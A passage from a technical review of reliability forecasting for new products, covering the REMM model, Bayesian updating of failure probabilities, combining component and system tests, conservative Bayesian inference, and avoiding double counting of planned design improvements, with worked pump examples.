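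A team that stops testing once it reaches its reliability target also has to choose the order of the tests, and nine tests have 362,880 possible orders. Both papers use an approximation to compare these orders. The printed formula mistakenly reduces the expected failures by the chance that a test misses a fault, when it should use the chance that the test finds one.

The main drawback of this version is the number of judgements it needs. According to Wilson and colleagues, a large design may have hundreds of concerns and as many tests. A 200 by 200 matrix has 40,000 cells, and even if most are zero, somebody has to decide which cells those are. The Poisson version needs only a mean and a detection time for each class. It seems adequate for a long list of minor concerns, but a few serious ones should have their own probabilities.

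### A growth test on an electronic system

Quigley and Walls illustrate their 2003 method with a growth test of a complex electronic system. In a growth test, engineers remove faults as they find them. The published data are a synthetic version of the real data. Before the test, interviewers asked the engineers individually about their concerns, and an analyst combined the answers into a Poisson prior.

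The test revealed no faults in the first 500 hours, three in the next 500, and one in the 500 after that. It also produced many failures with no identifiable fault, which the team later traced to an external problem with the test. If the analyst had counted these failures as design faults, the estimates would have been badly wrong.

At 500 hours, the formula for the detection time had no finite answer because it divides by the number of faults found, which was zero. Later in the test, the formula gave the project manager an estimate of the chance of finding at least one more fault in the next 1,000 hours. The best estimate was satisfactory, but the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was not. This supported a decision to raise the stress levels to bring out faults that the team believed were still in the design.

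Quigley and Walls used simulated tests to check the approximation behind these intervals. It was least reliable when a test had revealed only one fault. With three or more faults, only 1 of 132 sets of simulations failed a goodness-of-fit test at the 1% significance level, the more lenient of the two levels they used.

However, the intervals cover only uncertainty about the detection time and treat λ as known. Suppose the four faults appeared in the middle of their 500-hour periods. If the engineers had expected 4 faults in total, the method would forecast 1.4 still hidden and a 50% chance of finding another in the next 1,000 hours. If they had expected 10, the figures would be 6.3 and 81%. Managers should therefore see the forecast for several values of λ before deciding how hard to test.

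Raising the stress also changes F. An hour at high stress may reveal more faults than an hour at normal stress, so the team can't simply add the hours together. Some of these faults may never cause trouble in normal use.

### What REMM's evaluation showed

REMM's second phase began in 2002 and aimed to validate both the statistical model and the wider process. *REMM evaluation process* (Marshall, Balderstone and colleagues, 2003) describes trials by five industrial partners. Their products included electronic, electrical, electromechanical and mechanical units, and ranged from a redesign to an almost entirely new product. The evaluation was still under way when the paper was written, and its early lessons concerned how to collect data, analyse in-service records and ask engineers about their concerns.

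In *Modelling to support reliability decisions during new product development*, Walls, Quigley and Marshall (2006) judge the model better than traditional approaches because it systematically combines data from different sources and measures the improvement that engineers achieve during development. Both are sensible advantages, but a model can have them and still forecast the wrong number of faults. They also report that the work contributed to a "partial transition" among the companies from demonstrating reliability to improving it.

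There is much better evidence that companies found REMM useful. The University of Strathclyde's *International standards and working practices of UK Aerospace & Defence industry* reports that Aero Engine Controls, part of the Rolls-Royce group, adopted the whole process and had used a procedure based on it for every new product since 2008. The electronics company Selex ES used the model to decide which parts of a design to improve. IEC 61164, the international standard on reliability growth, includes the model as one of its three growth models. The university wrote this account to demonstrate the impact of its own research, and the account relies largely on letters from engineers and officials. It does not compare the number of faults the model forecast with the number that appeared in service.

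Jones, who designed REMM's database, also calls the project a great success, though by 2008 no company had taken all of it, only the parts it wanted. Looking back over almost 25 years of work on reliability prediction, Jones sees only limited success in finding a method that is both accurate and practical, because the most accurate techniques often need more data or computing than companies will pay for. Jones met this problem when an attempt to train a neural network on REMM's own database had limited success, partly because it was hard to extract enough good data. A proper check of the fault forecasts would also need good records, including the engineers' original concerns and every fault that later appeared in service.

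## Revising the model with test and operating evidence

Once parts of a new system can be tested, the team has to decide how much each test result should change the forecast. The basic calculation is short, but applying it to the wrong quantity can make the system look much safer than the evidence supports.

### Updating a failure probability

The beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, as the gamma distribution does for a failure rate. Despite its name, it has no connection with the beta factor for common-cause failures. For a failure probability p, the density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to

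p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1).

If trials are independent, the likelihood of r failures in n trials is proportional to p^r × (1−p)^(n−r). Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, Beta(a + r, b + n − r), with a mean of

(a + r) / (a + b + n).

The cooling team's prior for p, the probability that a pump fails during a normal 200-hour run, was Beta(1, 49), with a mean of 0.02. Engineers then ran 100 pump trials of the same length, and no pump failed. The posterior was Beta(1, 149), with a mean of 1/150, or 0.0067. The probability that p is above 0.02 fell from 37% to 5%. With one failure in the 100 trials, the posterior mean would have been 2/150, or 0.013.

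### Credit that a test has not earned

With a beta factor of 10%, the fault tree gave a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 that one cause disables both pumps. Software that stores the beta factor as a fixed fraction will recalculate this after the trials as 0.1 × 0.0067 = 0.00067. The probability that the unit stops then falls from 0.0033 to

0.001 + 0.00067 + (0.9 × 0.0067)² ≈ 0.0017.

The forecast has halved, mostly because of shared failures, which the trials did not test. The engineers ran one pump at a time on a rig in clean water, so grit had no chance to stop two pumps together. If the shared failure keeps its probability of 0.002, the total is

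0.001 + 0.002 + 0.00004 ≈ 0.0030.

The beta factor then has to rise to 25%, because independent failures now have a probability of about 0.006 and shared failures make up 0.002 of the total 0.008. A team that updates its pump estimates with test results should therefore enter the shared failure as a separate event with its own prior.

Running the complete unit tests for shared failures, but the team learns slowly from it. If the team's prior for the probability of a shared failure on each run is Beta(1, 499), which has a mean of 0.002, 100 runs without a shared failure lower the mean only to 1/600, or about 0.0017.

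### Combining component and system results

A test of the whole system also provides information about its parts. Wilson and Fronczyk give an example with three parts, in which the system fails if any part fails. Its reliability S is therefore R₁R₂R₃, the product of the parts' reliabilities. The likelihood of all the test results is

R₁⁸(1−R₁)² × R₂⁷(1−R₂)² × R₃³(1−R₃) × S¹⁰(1−S)².

The first three terms come from tests of the separate parts, and the last comes from 12 tests of the system. The final column of the table gives the reliabilities that make all the results together most likely.

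| | Successes | Tests | Estimate from its own tests | Estimate from all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Part 2 | 7 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Part 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| System | 10 | 12 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The part tests alone imply a system reliability of only 0.47, so the good system results raise the estimate for every part. The estimate for part 3 rises most because that part had only four tests of its own. The combined figure of 0.68 does not show that the part tests and system tests disagree. If the parts had the reliabilities in the fourth column, the system would pass ten or more of 12 tests only about 1% of the time. With so few part tests, chance could explain much of the gap, but the team should also check whether the bench tests were harsher than normal use.

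Maranzano and Spall (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Reliability Estimation from Subsystem and Full-System Tests*, combine data from both kinds of test without a prior, and apply their method to an aircraft-missile system and a coolant injection system. Hamada, Martz and colleagues (2003), in *A Fully Bayesian Approach for Combining Multilevel Failure Information*, use priors in a method that covers a whole fault tree. It accepts failure data for basic events and higher-level events, and automatically carries information from the higher levels to the lower ones. The version published in 2004 specifies that data from different levels must not overlap in time. If a pump fails during a test of the whole unit, recording it as both a pump failure and a unit failure would count the same evidence twice.

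Sometimes technicians know that a system failed but not which part was responsible. *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (Wilson, Graves and colleagues, 2006) describes a method that can still use such results. The likelihood is one minus the probability that all the suspected parts worked. For a pump with a reliability of 0.98 and a controller with a reliability of 0.999, it is 1 − (0.98 × 0.999), or about 0.021. The pump accounts for about 95% of this, so the result mainly lowers the pump's estimated reliability.

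Engineers can also learn from items that have not failed by measuring their wear. Wilson, Graves and colleagues simulated 80 items that were 20 years old, of which only four had failed, and added one measurement of an item's condition for each year of age. The resulting forecast was considerably better than one based on the failure times alone, but was still very uncertain a few years ahead. The cooling team could collect similar data by measuring the pump seals at each service.

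### Priors that contradict each other

Priors for the parts imply a prior for the system. Analysts who want to claim no knowledge often treat every reliability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which gives a mean of 0.5. If they do this for each of three independent parts, the system's reliability has a mean of 0.5³, or 0.125, and only a 3% chance of exceeding 0.5. With ten parts, the mean is below 0.001. Wilson and Fronczyk warn about this unintended pessimism. An analyst who also gave the system its own prior with a mean of 0.5 would contradict the priors for the parts.

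Carefully chosen priors can conflict too. The cooling team's figures for the pumps, the controller and shared failures imply that the unit will stop with probability 0.0033. A project manager who knows the company's older units might say 0.0005. The model can have only one set of unknowns, so the team should keep the part probabilities and calculate the unit's probability from them. The team can then enter the manager's opinion as imaginary system tests, such as one failure in 2,000 runs, which will lower the estimates for the parts. But if the manager and the engineers relied on the same old records, this also counts evidence twice. Before combining the figures, the team should ask the manager which part estimate is too high.

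Hierarchical models address another cause of the contradiction, the assumption that the parts' reliabilities are independent. Parts from one manufacturer tend to be good or bad together. In the extreme case, ten parts share a single unknown reliability R, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The system's mean reliability is then the average of R¹⁰, which is 1/11, or about 9%, compared with less than 0.1% if the parts' reliabilities are independent. A hierarchical model lies between these extremes. It treats the parts' reliabilities as drawn from a common distribution, and a successful system test improves the estimate of that distribution.

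The common distribution can also cover different systems. *A hierarchical model for estimating the early reliability of complex systems* (Johnson, Moosman and Cotter, 2005) addresses new systems with few or no test results of their own. The model uses information from comparable systems by other manufacturers. It also includes a "quality" index that treats experienced and inexperienced manufacturers separately, so someone still has to decide which group a manufacturer belongs to.

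### Asking the experts again

The team can show the engineers the results and ask for new probabilities instead of updating the old ones by formula. Bedford and colleagues compare a statistical model to a lens through which the analyst views the data. A poorly chosen model can filter out the most important observations.

For example, a team tests ten pumps for 1,000 hours each, replacing any that fail. There are three failures, all in the last 100 hours. With a constant failure rate and the earlier gamma prior of 2 failures in 20,000 hours, the new estimate is 5/30,000, or 0.00017 per hour. That implies a 15% chance that a pump will fail in the next 1,000 hours. The calculation uses only the number of failures and the total running time, so it would give the same answer if the failures had come in the first week. An engineer who sees when the failures happened will suspect that the seals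 have started to wear out, and may put the chance at 60%.

The gap between 15% and 60% is a reason to check the model. If the failure rate were constant, the chance of all three failures falling in the last tenth of the test would be 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000. The engineer is probably right, and the team needs a model in which the rate rises with age. In other cases, the engineer may be overreacting to a dramatic failure. Bedford and colleagues note that the difference can come from the model's filtering, the expert's inconsistency, or both.

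To avoid anchoring, the engineers should give their new probabilities before they see the calculated posterior. The analyst must not then update those probabilities with the same test results, because the engineers have already taken the results into account.

Repeating the questions can also improve the engineers' judgement, but only with the right feedback. Bedford and colleagues cite four conditions from the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff: plenty of practice on similar tasks, clear-cut outcomes, feedback specific to the task, and an open admission that there is something to learn. They report extensive evidence that these conditions are often not met in practice. They are hard to meet in design work, where an engineer may wait years to learn whether a seal lasted. Forecasting short-term results, such as how many pumps will fail in next month's test, would give engineers more practice.

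### When the data contradict the prior

Updating a beta prior can hide a serious conflict between the prior and the data. One team expects pumps to fail in 2% of trials, uses the usual Beta(1, 49) prior, and then sees 21 failures in 50 trials. Another team starts with Beta(11, 39), expects 22%, and sees 11 failures in 50. Both end up with Beta(22, 78), which has a mean of 0.22 and a 90% range of about 0.16 to 0.29. The second team has good reason for its confidence, but the first should suspect a serious problem with its prior, its test or its pumps, and the posterior doesn't show this. *Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (2016) describes the result as "a false sense of certainty".

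Before updating, the team can calculate how surprising the results are. Under the Beta(1, 49) prior, the chance of five or more failures in 50 trials is 3%, and the chance of 21 or more is below one in ten million. Wilson and Fronczyk recommend examining the data that a prior predicts. Five failures would be a sensible point for the cooling team to stop and investigate.

Another remedy is to use a set of priors. The engineers might say that their prior mean is between 0.01 and 0.03, and that their knowledge is equivalent to 10 to 50 trials. The team then updates each combination. With one failure in 50 trials, the posterior means run from 0.015 to 0.025. With 21 failures they run from 0.215 to 0.355, a range 14 times as wide. The range widens because the weight of the prior matters much more when the prior and the data disagree. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data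 Conflict* (2016) applies the same idea to component lifetimes, so that a conflict between earlier component tests and the running system leads to a more cautious forecast. *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement* (2016) notes that analysts have also used sets of priors for common-cause failures. However, the resulting range may be too wide to settle whether the system meets its requirement.

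### Evidence from tests unlike real use

Prior and data can also agree when the test was too easy. Suppose a customer's water is gritty a fifth of the time, and the engineers keep their earlier failure probabilities of 0.01 in clean water and 0.06 in gritty water. The average is 0.02, as before. All 100 failure-free trials used clean water. If the prior for clean water is Beta(1, 99), that probability falls to 1/200, or 0.005, but the other stays at 0.06 unless the engineers think that good results in clean water make good results in grit more likely. The average is then

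(0.8 × 0.005) + (0.2 × 0.06) = 0.016,

compared with 0.0067 if the team treats the trials as fully realistic. Giving the trials less weight, as teams do with data from older systems, would also limit the improvement, but it would not tell anyone to run the next trials with grit.

Tests under realistic conditions can still mislead if failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with one extra quantity, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If runs are independent, a pump that fails in 2% of them over the long term has a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of completing 100 in a row without a failure. If each failure has a 90% chance of being followed by another, perhaps because gritty water arrives in long spells, that chance rises to 80%, so a failure-free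 record is much weaker evidence that the pump is good. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. The cooling team could reduce the problem by spreading its trials over different sites and seasons.

### Bayes linear adjustment

All these calculations need a full prior distribution, or several. Bayes linear methods need only means, variances and covariances, where a covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. For an unknown X and data D, the adjusted values are

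adjusted mean = E(X) + [cov(X, D) / var(D)] × (D − E(D)),
adjusted variance = var(X) − cov(X, D)² / var(D).

Here X is the pump's failure probability, and D is the number of failures in 100 trials. The engineers give only a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.0196, which is a variance of 0.000384. The other quantities follow from these:

E(D) = 100 × 0.02 = 2,
cov(X, D) = 100 × 0.000384 = 0.0384,
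var(D) = 100² × 0.000384 + 100 × 0.0192 = 5.76.

The first part of var(D) comes from uncertainty about X, and the second from chance, since 0.0192 is the average of X(1 − X). If there are no failures, the adjusted mean is

0.02 + (0.0384/5.76) × (0 − 2) = 0.0067,

the same as with the beta prior. *Generalised Bayes Linear Inference* (2024) gives the condition for this agreement, which is that the ordinary posterior mean must be a straight-line function of the data. For the pump it is (1 + r)/150.

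Bayes linear adjustment gives a standard deviation of 0.011 whatever the trials show, whereas the beta posterior has a standard deviation of 0.007 after no failures and 0.019 after eight. The adjustment therefore gives no warning when the results contradict the prior. It also doesn't produce a distribution, so it can't give the probability that the pump meets a target.

In return, the approach makes it easy to link many quantities. For example, the engineers might describe the difference between the production pump and the prototype as having a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. The adjusted mean for the production pump is then also 0.0067, and its standard deviation is √(0.000128 + 0.0001), or 0.015. *Bayes linear variance structure learning for inspection of large scale physical systems* (2013) uses the approach where specifying full priors would be impractical.

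Engineers don't naturally think in means and variances, so Revie, Bedford and Walls (2010), in *Evaluation of elicitation methods to quantify Bayes linear models*, ask for three percentiles instead. They estimate the mean as

0.63 × median + 0.185 × (5th percentile + 95th percentile).

An engineer who gives 0.001, 0.014 and 0.059 for the pump therefore has a mean of 0.020. A similar formula gives the variance.

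Covariances are harder to elicit. Revie and colleagues asked 23 postgraduate students about three pairs of related quantities, such as a vehicle fleet's average distance to failure and the distance one vehicle would cover. In the best of four methods, students estimated how the second quantity would change if the first rose, and how uncertain they would remain about the second if they knew the first. This method gave acceptable correlations in 67 of 69 cases. The worst method, in which students estimated how much less uncertain they would be about one quantity after learning the other, did so in only 41. Many students agreed that the quantities were related but did not think that learning one would reduce their uncertainty about the other, as it must under the Bayes linear formula.

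In *Evaluation of Bayes Linear Modelling to Support Reliability Assessment During Procurement*, Revie (2008) applied Bayes linear modelling to two live projects at Britain's Ministry of Defence. One was a choice between three contractors, and the other combined test data and expert opinion on two systems about to enter service. Revie reports that the method gave the decision-makers excellent support, which is a judgement of its usefulness, not of the accuracy of its forecasts.

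### Conservative Bayesian inference

Experts who advise on safety may be willing to give one or two probabilities but not a whole distribution. In the early 1990s, the designers of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain wanted to claim that its protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the software has to act). Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that industry experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could support a stronger claim, and the regulators accepted this figure. Later tests under representative conditions supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

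Part of the reasoning at the time seems to have been that experts who were fairly confident in the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain. Bishop and colleagues examine a similar argument, in which an expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is below 0.00001 and so treats 0.001 as a safe figure. The expert has given no opinion about the remaining 1%. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the software has a failure probability of 0.00001 with 99% probability and otherwise always fails, so the chance of failure on the next demand is

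0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

This is ten times the supposedly safe figure. Justifying 0.001 would require the expert's doubt to be below about 0.1%. Bishop and colleagues say this conservatism is "very unforgiving" until there is extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

Conservative Bayesian inference extends the argument to test results. The analyst considers every prior that fits the stated beliefs, updates each, and reports the worst answer. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, prove that the worst prior puts all the probability of each stated interval on a single point. If interval i has probability pᵢ and its point is xᵢ, the chance of failure after 100 successes is

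Σ pᵢxᵢ(1−xᵢ)¹⁰⁰ / Σ pᵢ(1−xᵢ)¹⁰⁰.

The analyst then looks for the points that maximise this value. The pump's Beta(1, 49) prior gives a 39% chance that p is at most 0.01 and a 90% chance that it is at most 0.046. The table shows what happens if the engineers will commit only to one or both of these statements.

| What the engineers state | Before the trials | No failures in 100 trials | One failure in 100 trials |
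|---|---|---|---|
| The full Beta(1, 49) | 0.020 | 0.0067 | 0.013 |
| Both probabilities | 0.13 | 0.014 | 0.047 |
| Only the 90% probability | 0.14 | 0.046 | 1 |

With both statements and no failures, the worst prior puts 39% probability on 0.01, 51% on about 0.023 and 10% on 0.046. With only the 90% statement, the engineers have said nothing about how likely values below 0.046 are, so the worst prior puts 90% on 0.046 itself, and no number of successful trials can bring the answer below 0.046.

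The seemingly absurd 1 in the last row, after 99 successes, arises because the worst prior puts the 90% on a pump that never fails and the other 10% on a pump that almost always fails. The one failure rules out the first pump, leaving only the second. Salako and Muhammad argue that calling this result too conservative is misguided, because it shows how little the stated beliefs support. To avoid it, the engineers have to state at least two probabilities.

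An assessor who specifies only part of a prior may need much more testing. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. Starting from a prior that treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, the assessor needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only two probabilities from that prior and assumes the worst about the rest, the number rises to 46,861. If one failure occurs, the totals are 9,229 and 52,320. Tens of thousands of trials are not feasible for a pump that needs 200 hours per trial, and an hour spent getting one more well-supported probability from the engineers may be more useful than months of testing.

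A worst case can also replace a judgement about how quickly faults appear. In Bloomfield and Guerra's *Process Modelling to Support Dependability Arguments*, the starting point is N, the estimated number of faults in software at release. A fault that causes failures at a rate f has a probability exp(−fT) of staying hidden for T hours, so after that time it adds f × exp(−fT) to the expected failure rate. This is largest when f = 1/T, because a faster fault would probably have appeared already and a slower one does less harm. If engineers remove each fault when it appears, the expected failure rate after T hours is therefore at most

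N / (eT), where e ≈ 2.718.

For the cooling unit, with 8 expected faults and a 1,000-hour test, the limit on the failure rate from new faults is 0.0029 per hour. The earlier forecast of 2.9 hidden faults with a mean detection time of 1,000 hours gives the same rate, because that detection time is the worst possible for a test of that length. With a mean of 5,000 hours, more faults would stay hidden, but the failure rate would be only 0.0013 per hour. Bloomfield and Guerra report that the limit is often 3 to 10 times too pessimistic. They also warn that a conservative model does not guarantee a conservative result, since the true rate can exceed the limit if the engineers expect 8 faults and there are 30.

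## Representing design decisions that have not been made

Tests can show how often a pump fails with a particular seal, but not which seal the team will choose. An early forecast depends on many such choices, including some by people who have not yet joined the project. If engineers treat these choices as chance events, they can count an improvement twice or rely on one that never happens.

### Reliability as a function of choices

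Bedford and colleagues write a measure of reliability as

r = r(d, p, u, m, c),

where the letters stand for the choices made in design, production, usage, maintenance and later changes. They consider it impractical to define this function exactly, but it describes what designers need to know, which is how reliability would respond if somebody chose differently.

For the cooling unit's pump, a small part of the function might look like this, with invented failure rates per 10,000 hours:

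| | Clean water | Gritty water |
|---|---|---|
| Service every 1,000 hours | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Service every 4,000 hours | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Bedford and colleagues also give a simpler version, in which production, usage and maintenance each subtract from the reliability of the design, and later changes add to it. Adding effects separately can give the wrong answer when they interact, as they do in the pump. Compared with the best case, grit alone adds 1.0 to the rate and infrequent service alone adds 0.5, so a sum would predict a rate of 2.0 for both together. The rate in the table is 6.0, because grit has four times as long to wear the seal between services.

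If E is the design envelope (the permitted conditions) and λ(e) is the failure rate under conditions e, the tolerance uncertainty is the interval

[min λ(e), max λ(e)], taken over all e in E,

which here runs from 0.5 to 6.0. This is not a 90% range. It gives no probability to any part of the interval, and further testing of the pump will not narrow it, but a decision can. If a contract allows at most 2 failures per 10,000 hours, the manufacturer can forbid gritty water, which reduces the interval to 0.5 to 1.0, or require service every 1,000 hours, which reduces it to 0.5 to 1.5. People often impose such rules after the design is supposedly finished. Designers who are trading reliability against cost therefore need to know how far later choices could narrow the interval.

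The interval covers only permitted conditions. If an operator pumps seawater through the unit years later, which Koehler would call forward casting, the rate may be well above 6.0.

### Probabilities for one's own decisions

Bedford and colleagues call a person's uncertainty about their own actions "volitional uncertainty". They hold that subjective probability cannot measure it, although an independent observer can assess it. For example, a project manager may not have decided whether to fit a better seal, which would reduce each pump's failure probability from 0.05 to 0.02. On this view, the manager cannot represent that indecision in the model by calling the seal "70% likely".

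An analyst could measure someone's probability for an event by offering them bets, but a bet on their own action can change what they do. Bedford and Cooke, in *An Introduction to Uncertainty, Probability and Decision Making*, imagine offering someone a choice between a prize for cleaning their cellar next weekend and the same prize if the Dow Jones index is lower at the end of the week. For $1 million, most people would choose the cellar and clean it, which implies that cleaning is the more likely event. For $1, they might prefer to bet on the index, which implies the opposite. The bets therefore do not reveal a fixed probability. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue more generally that a bet on an action someone is still considering just adds a reward to that action. Spohn (2007), in *The Core of Free Will*, argues that a person asking "What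 shall I do?" weighs aims and consequences, not how likely they are to choose each option.

Some philosophers disagree. In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) critically examines the betting argument and concludes that bets are a less reliable guide to probability than people had assumed, not that the probability is missing. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rebuts many of the arguments against such probabilities and suggests uses for the probabilities. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about words.

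An engineering team can avoid this dispute, because averaging over its own choice is bad practice in any case. With 70% for the seal, the manager's forecast would be

(0.7 × 0.02) + (0.3 × 0.05) = 0.029.

If the requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.03, the design appears to pass. The manager might then drop the seal to save money, leaving a pump with a failure probability of 0.05. To choose sensibly, the manager needs to see separate probabilities for the pump with the seal (0.02) and without it (0.05).

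For a buyer who cannot influence the choice and thinks the seal 70% likely, 0.029 is the right forecast. This situation is common, since Fenton and Neil report that clients or procurement agencies very often carry out the reliability assessment. The buyer still has to remember that both pumps will get the same seal. The probability that both fail, if their failures are otherwise independent, is

(0.7 × 0.02²) + (0.3 × 0.05²) ≈ 0.0010,

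whereas squaring 0.029 gives 0.0008.

People can sometimes take an observer's view of themselves. Liu and Price quote the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who accepted that someone can predict their own later actions, but only by "dissociating one's future self". A manager could reasonably estimate how likely the company is to still service its pumps on time in ten years, when other people will be in charge.

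### Decision nodes and scenarios

An influence diagram uses different nodes for decisions and chance events. *Towards risk-informed PBSHM* (2023), a paper on monitoring the condition of structures, describes how to make one from a Bayesian network by adding square nodes for decisions and diamond-shaped nodes for utility, which is how much the decision-maker values each outcome. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (2013) gives the example of smoking as a decision and lung cancer as a chance event. The choice of seal becomes a square node with an arrow to each pump. The analyst gives this node no probability and calculates the forecast once for each option.

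Such a diagram assumes a single decision-maker, as *Theory-Based Inductive Learning* (2013) explains. The choice of seal is therefore a decision node in the manufacturer's diagram but a chance node in the buyer's. Two companies that share one model need to agree whose decisions it represents.

An arrow into a decision node shows what the decision-maker will know when choosing, according to *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (2019). This matters when a choice can wait. Suppose the engineers think it 50% likely that a customer's water will damage the standard seal:

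| Pump failure probability | Standard seal | Better seal |
|---|---|---|
| Water damages seals | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Water is harmless | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.05 | 0.02 |

A failure costs £100,000 and the better seal costs £4,000. If the manager has to choose now, the better seal saves an average of £3,000 in failure costs, which is less than its price. If the manager can test the water first, the company can fit the seal only where it saves £6,000. The expected cost per pump then falls from £5,000 to £4,000, so a conclusive water test is worth up to £1,000 per pump. *Distributional Uncertainty and Adaptive Decision-Making in System Co-design* (2026) includes this kind of delayed decision in mathematical models of design.

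Here the manager can fairly claim a 50% chance of fitting the better seal, because the choice follows a fixed rule and depends on an uncertain test result. The forecast under this plan is 0.02, the same as if every pump had the better seal.

A team can also skip the diagram and ask the engineers for a separate estimate in each scenario. Bedford and colleagues consider this feasible when there are only a few options. But two seals, two kinds of water, three service intervals and two suppliers make 24 scenarios, and asking for three percentiles in each means 72 answers about one pump. A choice on a continuous scale, such as any service interval from 500 to 5,000 hours, is harder still, and Bedford and colleagues knew of little work on it. They mention a method by Cooke and Jager that approximates the probability with a Taylor series, which starts from one case and adds the effects of changing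 each parameter. If the analyst includes only the separate effects, the approximation will miss the interaction between grit and infrequent service. It seems better to ask about the few choices likely to interact and to fix the others at stated values.

### Counting a planned seal twice

Double counting begins when an expert includes a planned improvement without mentioning it. A designer who has spent weeks on the new seal may naturally picture the pump with the seal in place and give a failure probability of 0.02. The analyst, who takes this as the figure for the pump as designed, then finds the seal on a list of planned improvements. It should cut failures from 0.05 to 0.02, so the analyst multiplies by 0.4:

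0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008.

The forecast is now two and a half times too low. For two pumps that fail independently, the forecast probability of losing both is more than six times too low.

The expert may also have averaged over the decision, as the buyer did. The table shows how each unstated assumption affects the later calculations.

| What the expert assumed | Expert's figure | Team credits the seal in full | Observer thinks the seal 70% likely |
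|---|---|---|---|
| No new seal | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.029 |
| New seal 70% likely | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| New seal fitted | 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

Only the top row is correct. The mistake is hard to spot afterwards because 0.008 is a perfectly plausible failure probability for a pump.

### Asking for the figure without corrective action

REMM avoids this by how it words its question. Walls and colleagues describe the interviewer asking for the chance that a concern will result in a fault in use, "assuming no corrective action is taken". For the pump, the answer should be 0.05 even if the designer is certain that the company will fit the new seal. The team can then account for the seal's effect once, in a separate step.

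The engineer may be unable to imagine the pump without the improvement. Someone who has only worked on thoroughly tested products has never seen what happens to an untested one, and the company's service records also come from designs that engineers had already corrected. If the designer planned the pump around the new seal, the pump may not work at all without it. Engineers may also interpret "corrective action" differently, for example by including or excluding a routine check of the drawings. Walls and colleagues do not report testing whether engineers can imagine a design without its improvements.

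An analyst can make the question easier by identifying the exact version of the drawings and listing the improvements to leave out. It also helps to ask for the figure both with and without the seal. If the designer says 0.05 without it and 0.02 with it, a reviewer can challenge the claimed benefit. If the designer says 0.02 both times, the analyst should find out whether the designer thinks the seal is useless or pictured it in both cases. Some double counting may remain, because a designer who starts from the familiar 0.02 may adjust too little. If the designer says 0.03 instead of 0.05 for the design without the seal, applying the seal's 60% reduction would give a forecast of 0.012 instead of 0.02.

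Engineers should also be careful when reusing a list of concerns from a focused FMEA in a statistical model. Walls and colleagues note that a concern in such an FMEA can stand for a weakness that someone will take responsibility for and fix, with an implied probability of failure close to 1. An analyst who copied ten such concerns into the model without adjusting their probabilities would forecast about ten faults.

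### Choosing tests before running them

A forecast that assumes no corrective action describes a version of the product that the team does not intend to sell, so the team still has to estimate what its planned tests will achieve. Although the team chooses which tests to run, the results depend on chance, and the team can average over the possible results in advance.

The value of each test depends on the rest of the plan. The concern about grit and leaking seals has a probability of 0.5, so the gritty-water trial, with its 60% detection rate, would find an average of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 faults. The second test, with its 50% detection rate, would find an average of 0.25 on its own, but only 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 after the trial.

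Wilson and colleagues give a formula for the expected reliability after a whole plan. It is the product, over all concerns i, of

1 − qᵢ × [1 − Rᵢ(t)] × Π(1 − sᵢⱼ).

Here qᵢ is the probability that the concern is a fault, Rᵢ(t) is the probability that the fault has not caused a failure by time t, and sᵢⱼ is the probability that test j reveals the fault. The last product is over the tests in the plan. If the grit fault has an 80% chance of causing a failure in the first year, the expected reliability for this concern is 0.60 with no tests, 0.84 with the trial and 0.92 with both tests. The formula assumes independence and that engineers completely remove every fault they find. A fix effectiveness factor allows for partial fixes.

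Quigley and Walls (2003), in *Cost-Benefit Modelling for Reliability Growth*, include costs in the calculation. In an example reconstructed from a real test programme, the engineers expected 7 faults, and a test of an earlier generation of the design indicated how quickly they would appear. Testing cost £500 an hour, and fixing a fault on test cost about £50,000. The project manager thought a fault in service would cost at least ten times as much, or about £420,000 after discounting for the delay. Finding a fault on test therefore saved about £370,000, so testing was worthwhile as long as the team could expect a fault at least every 740 hours. The expected rate started at one fault every 450 hours and fell to one every 740 after about 1,500 hours of testing. Quigley and Walls suggest that the company's plan to stop at 1,000 hours may have been premature.

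The extra 500 hours would gain very little, however. Ignoring interest during the test, these figures give an expected net saving of £194,000 after 1,000 hours and £213,000 after 1,500. The saving depends far more on the cost of a fault in service. If that were seven times the cost of a fix on test instead of ten, the 1,000-hour test would lose about £42,000. This multiple is also the hardest number to estimate, so the manager should settle it before debating the length of the test.

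When several tasks are possible, the team also has to choose a combination of them. Walls, Quigley and Johnston (2006) use integer programming, a way of optimising yes-or-no choices, to find the cheapest selection and sequence of tasks that meets the reliability requirement in the time available. In *Allocation of tasks for reliability growth using multi-attribute utility*, Wilson and Quigley (2016) instead choose the set of tasks with the best expected combined score for cost, time and reliability.

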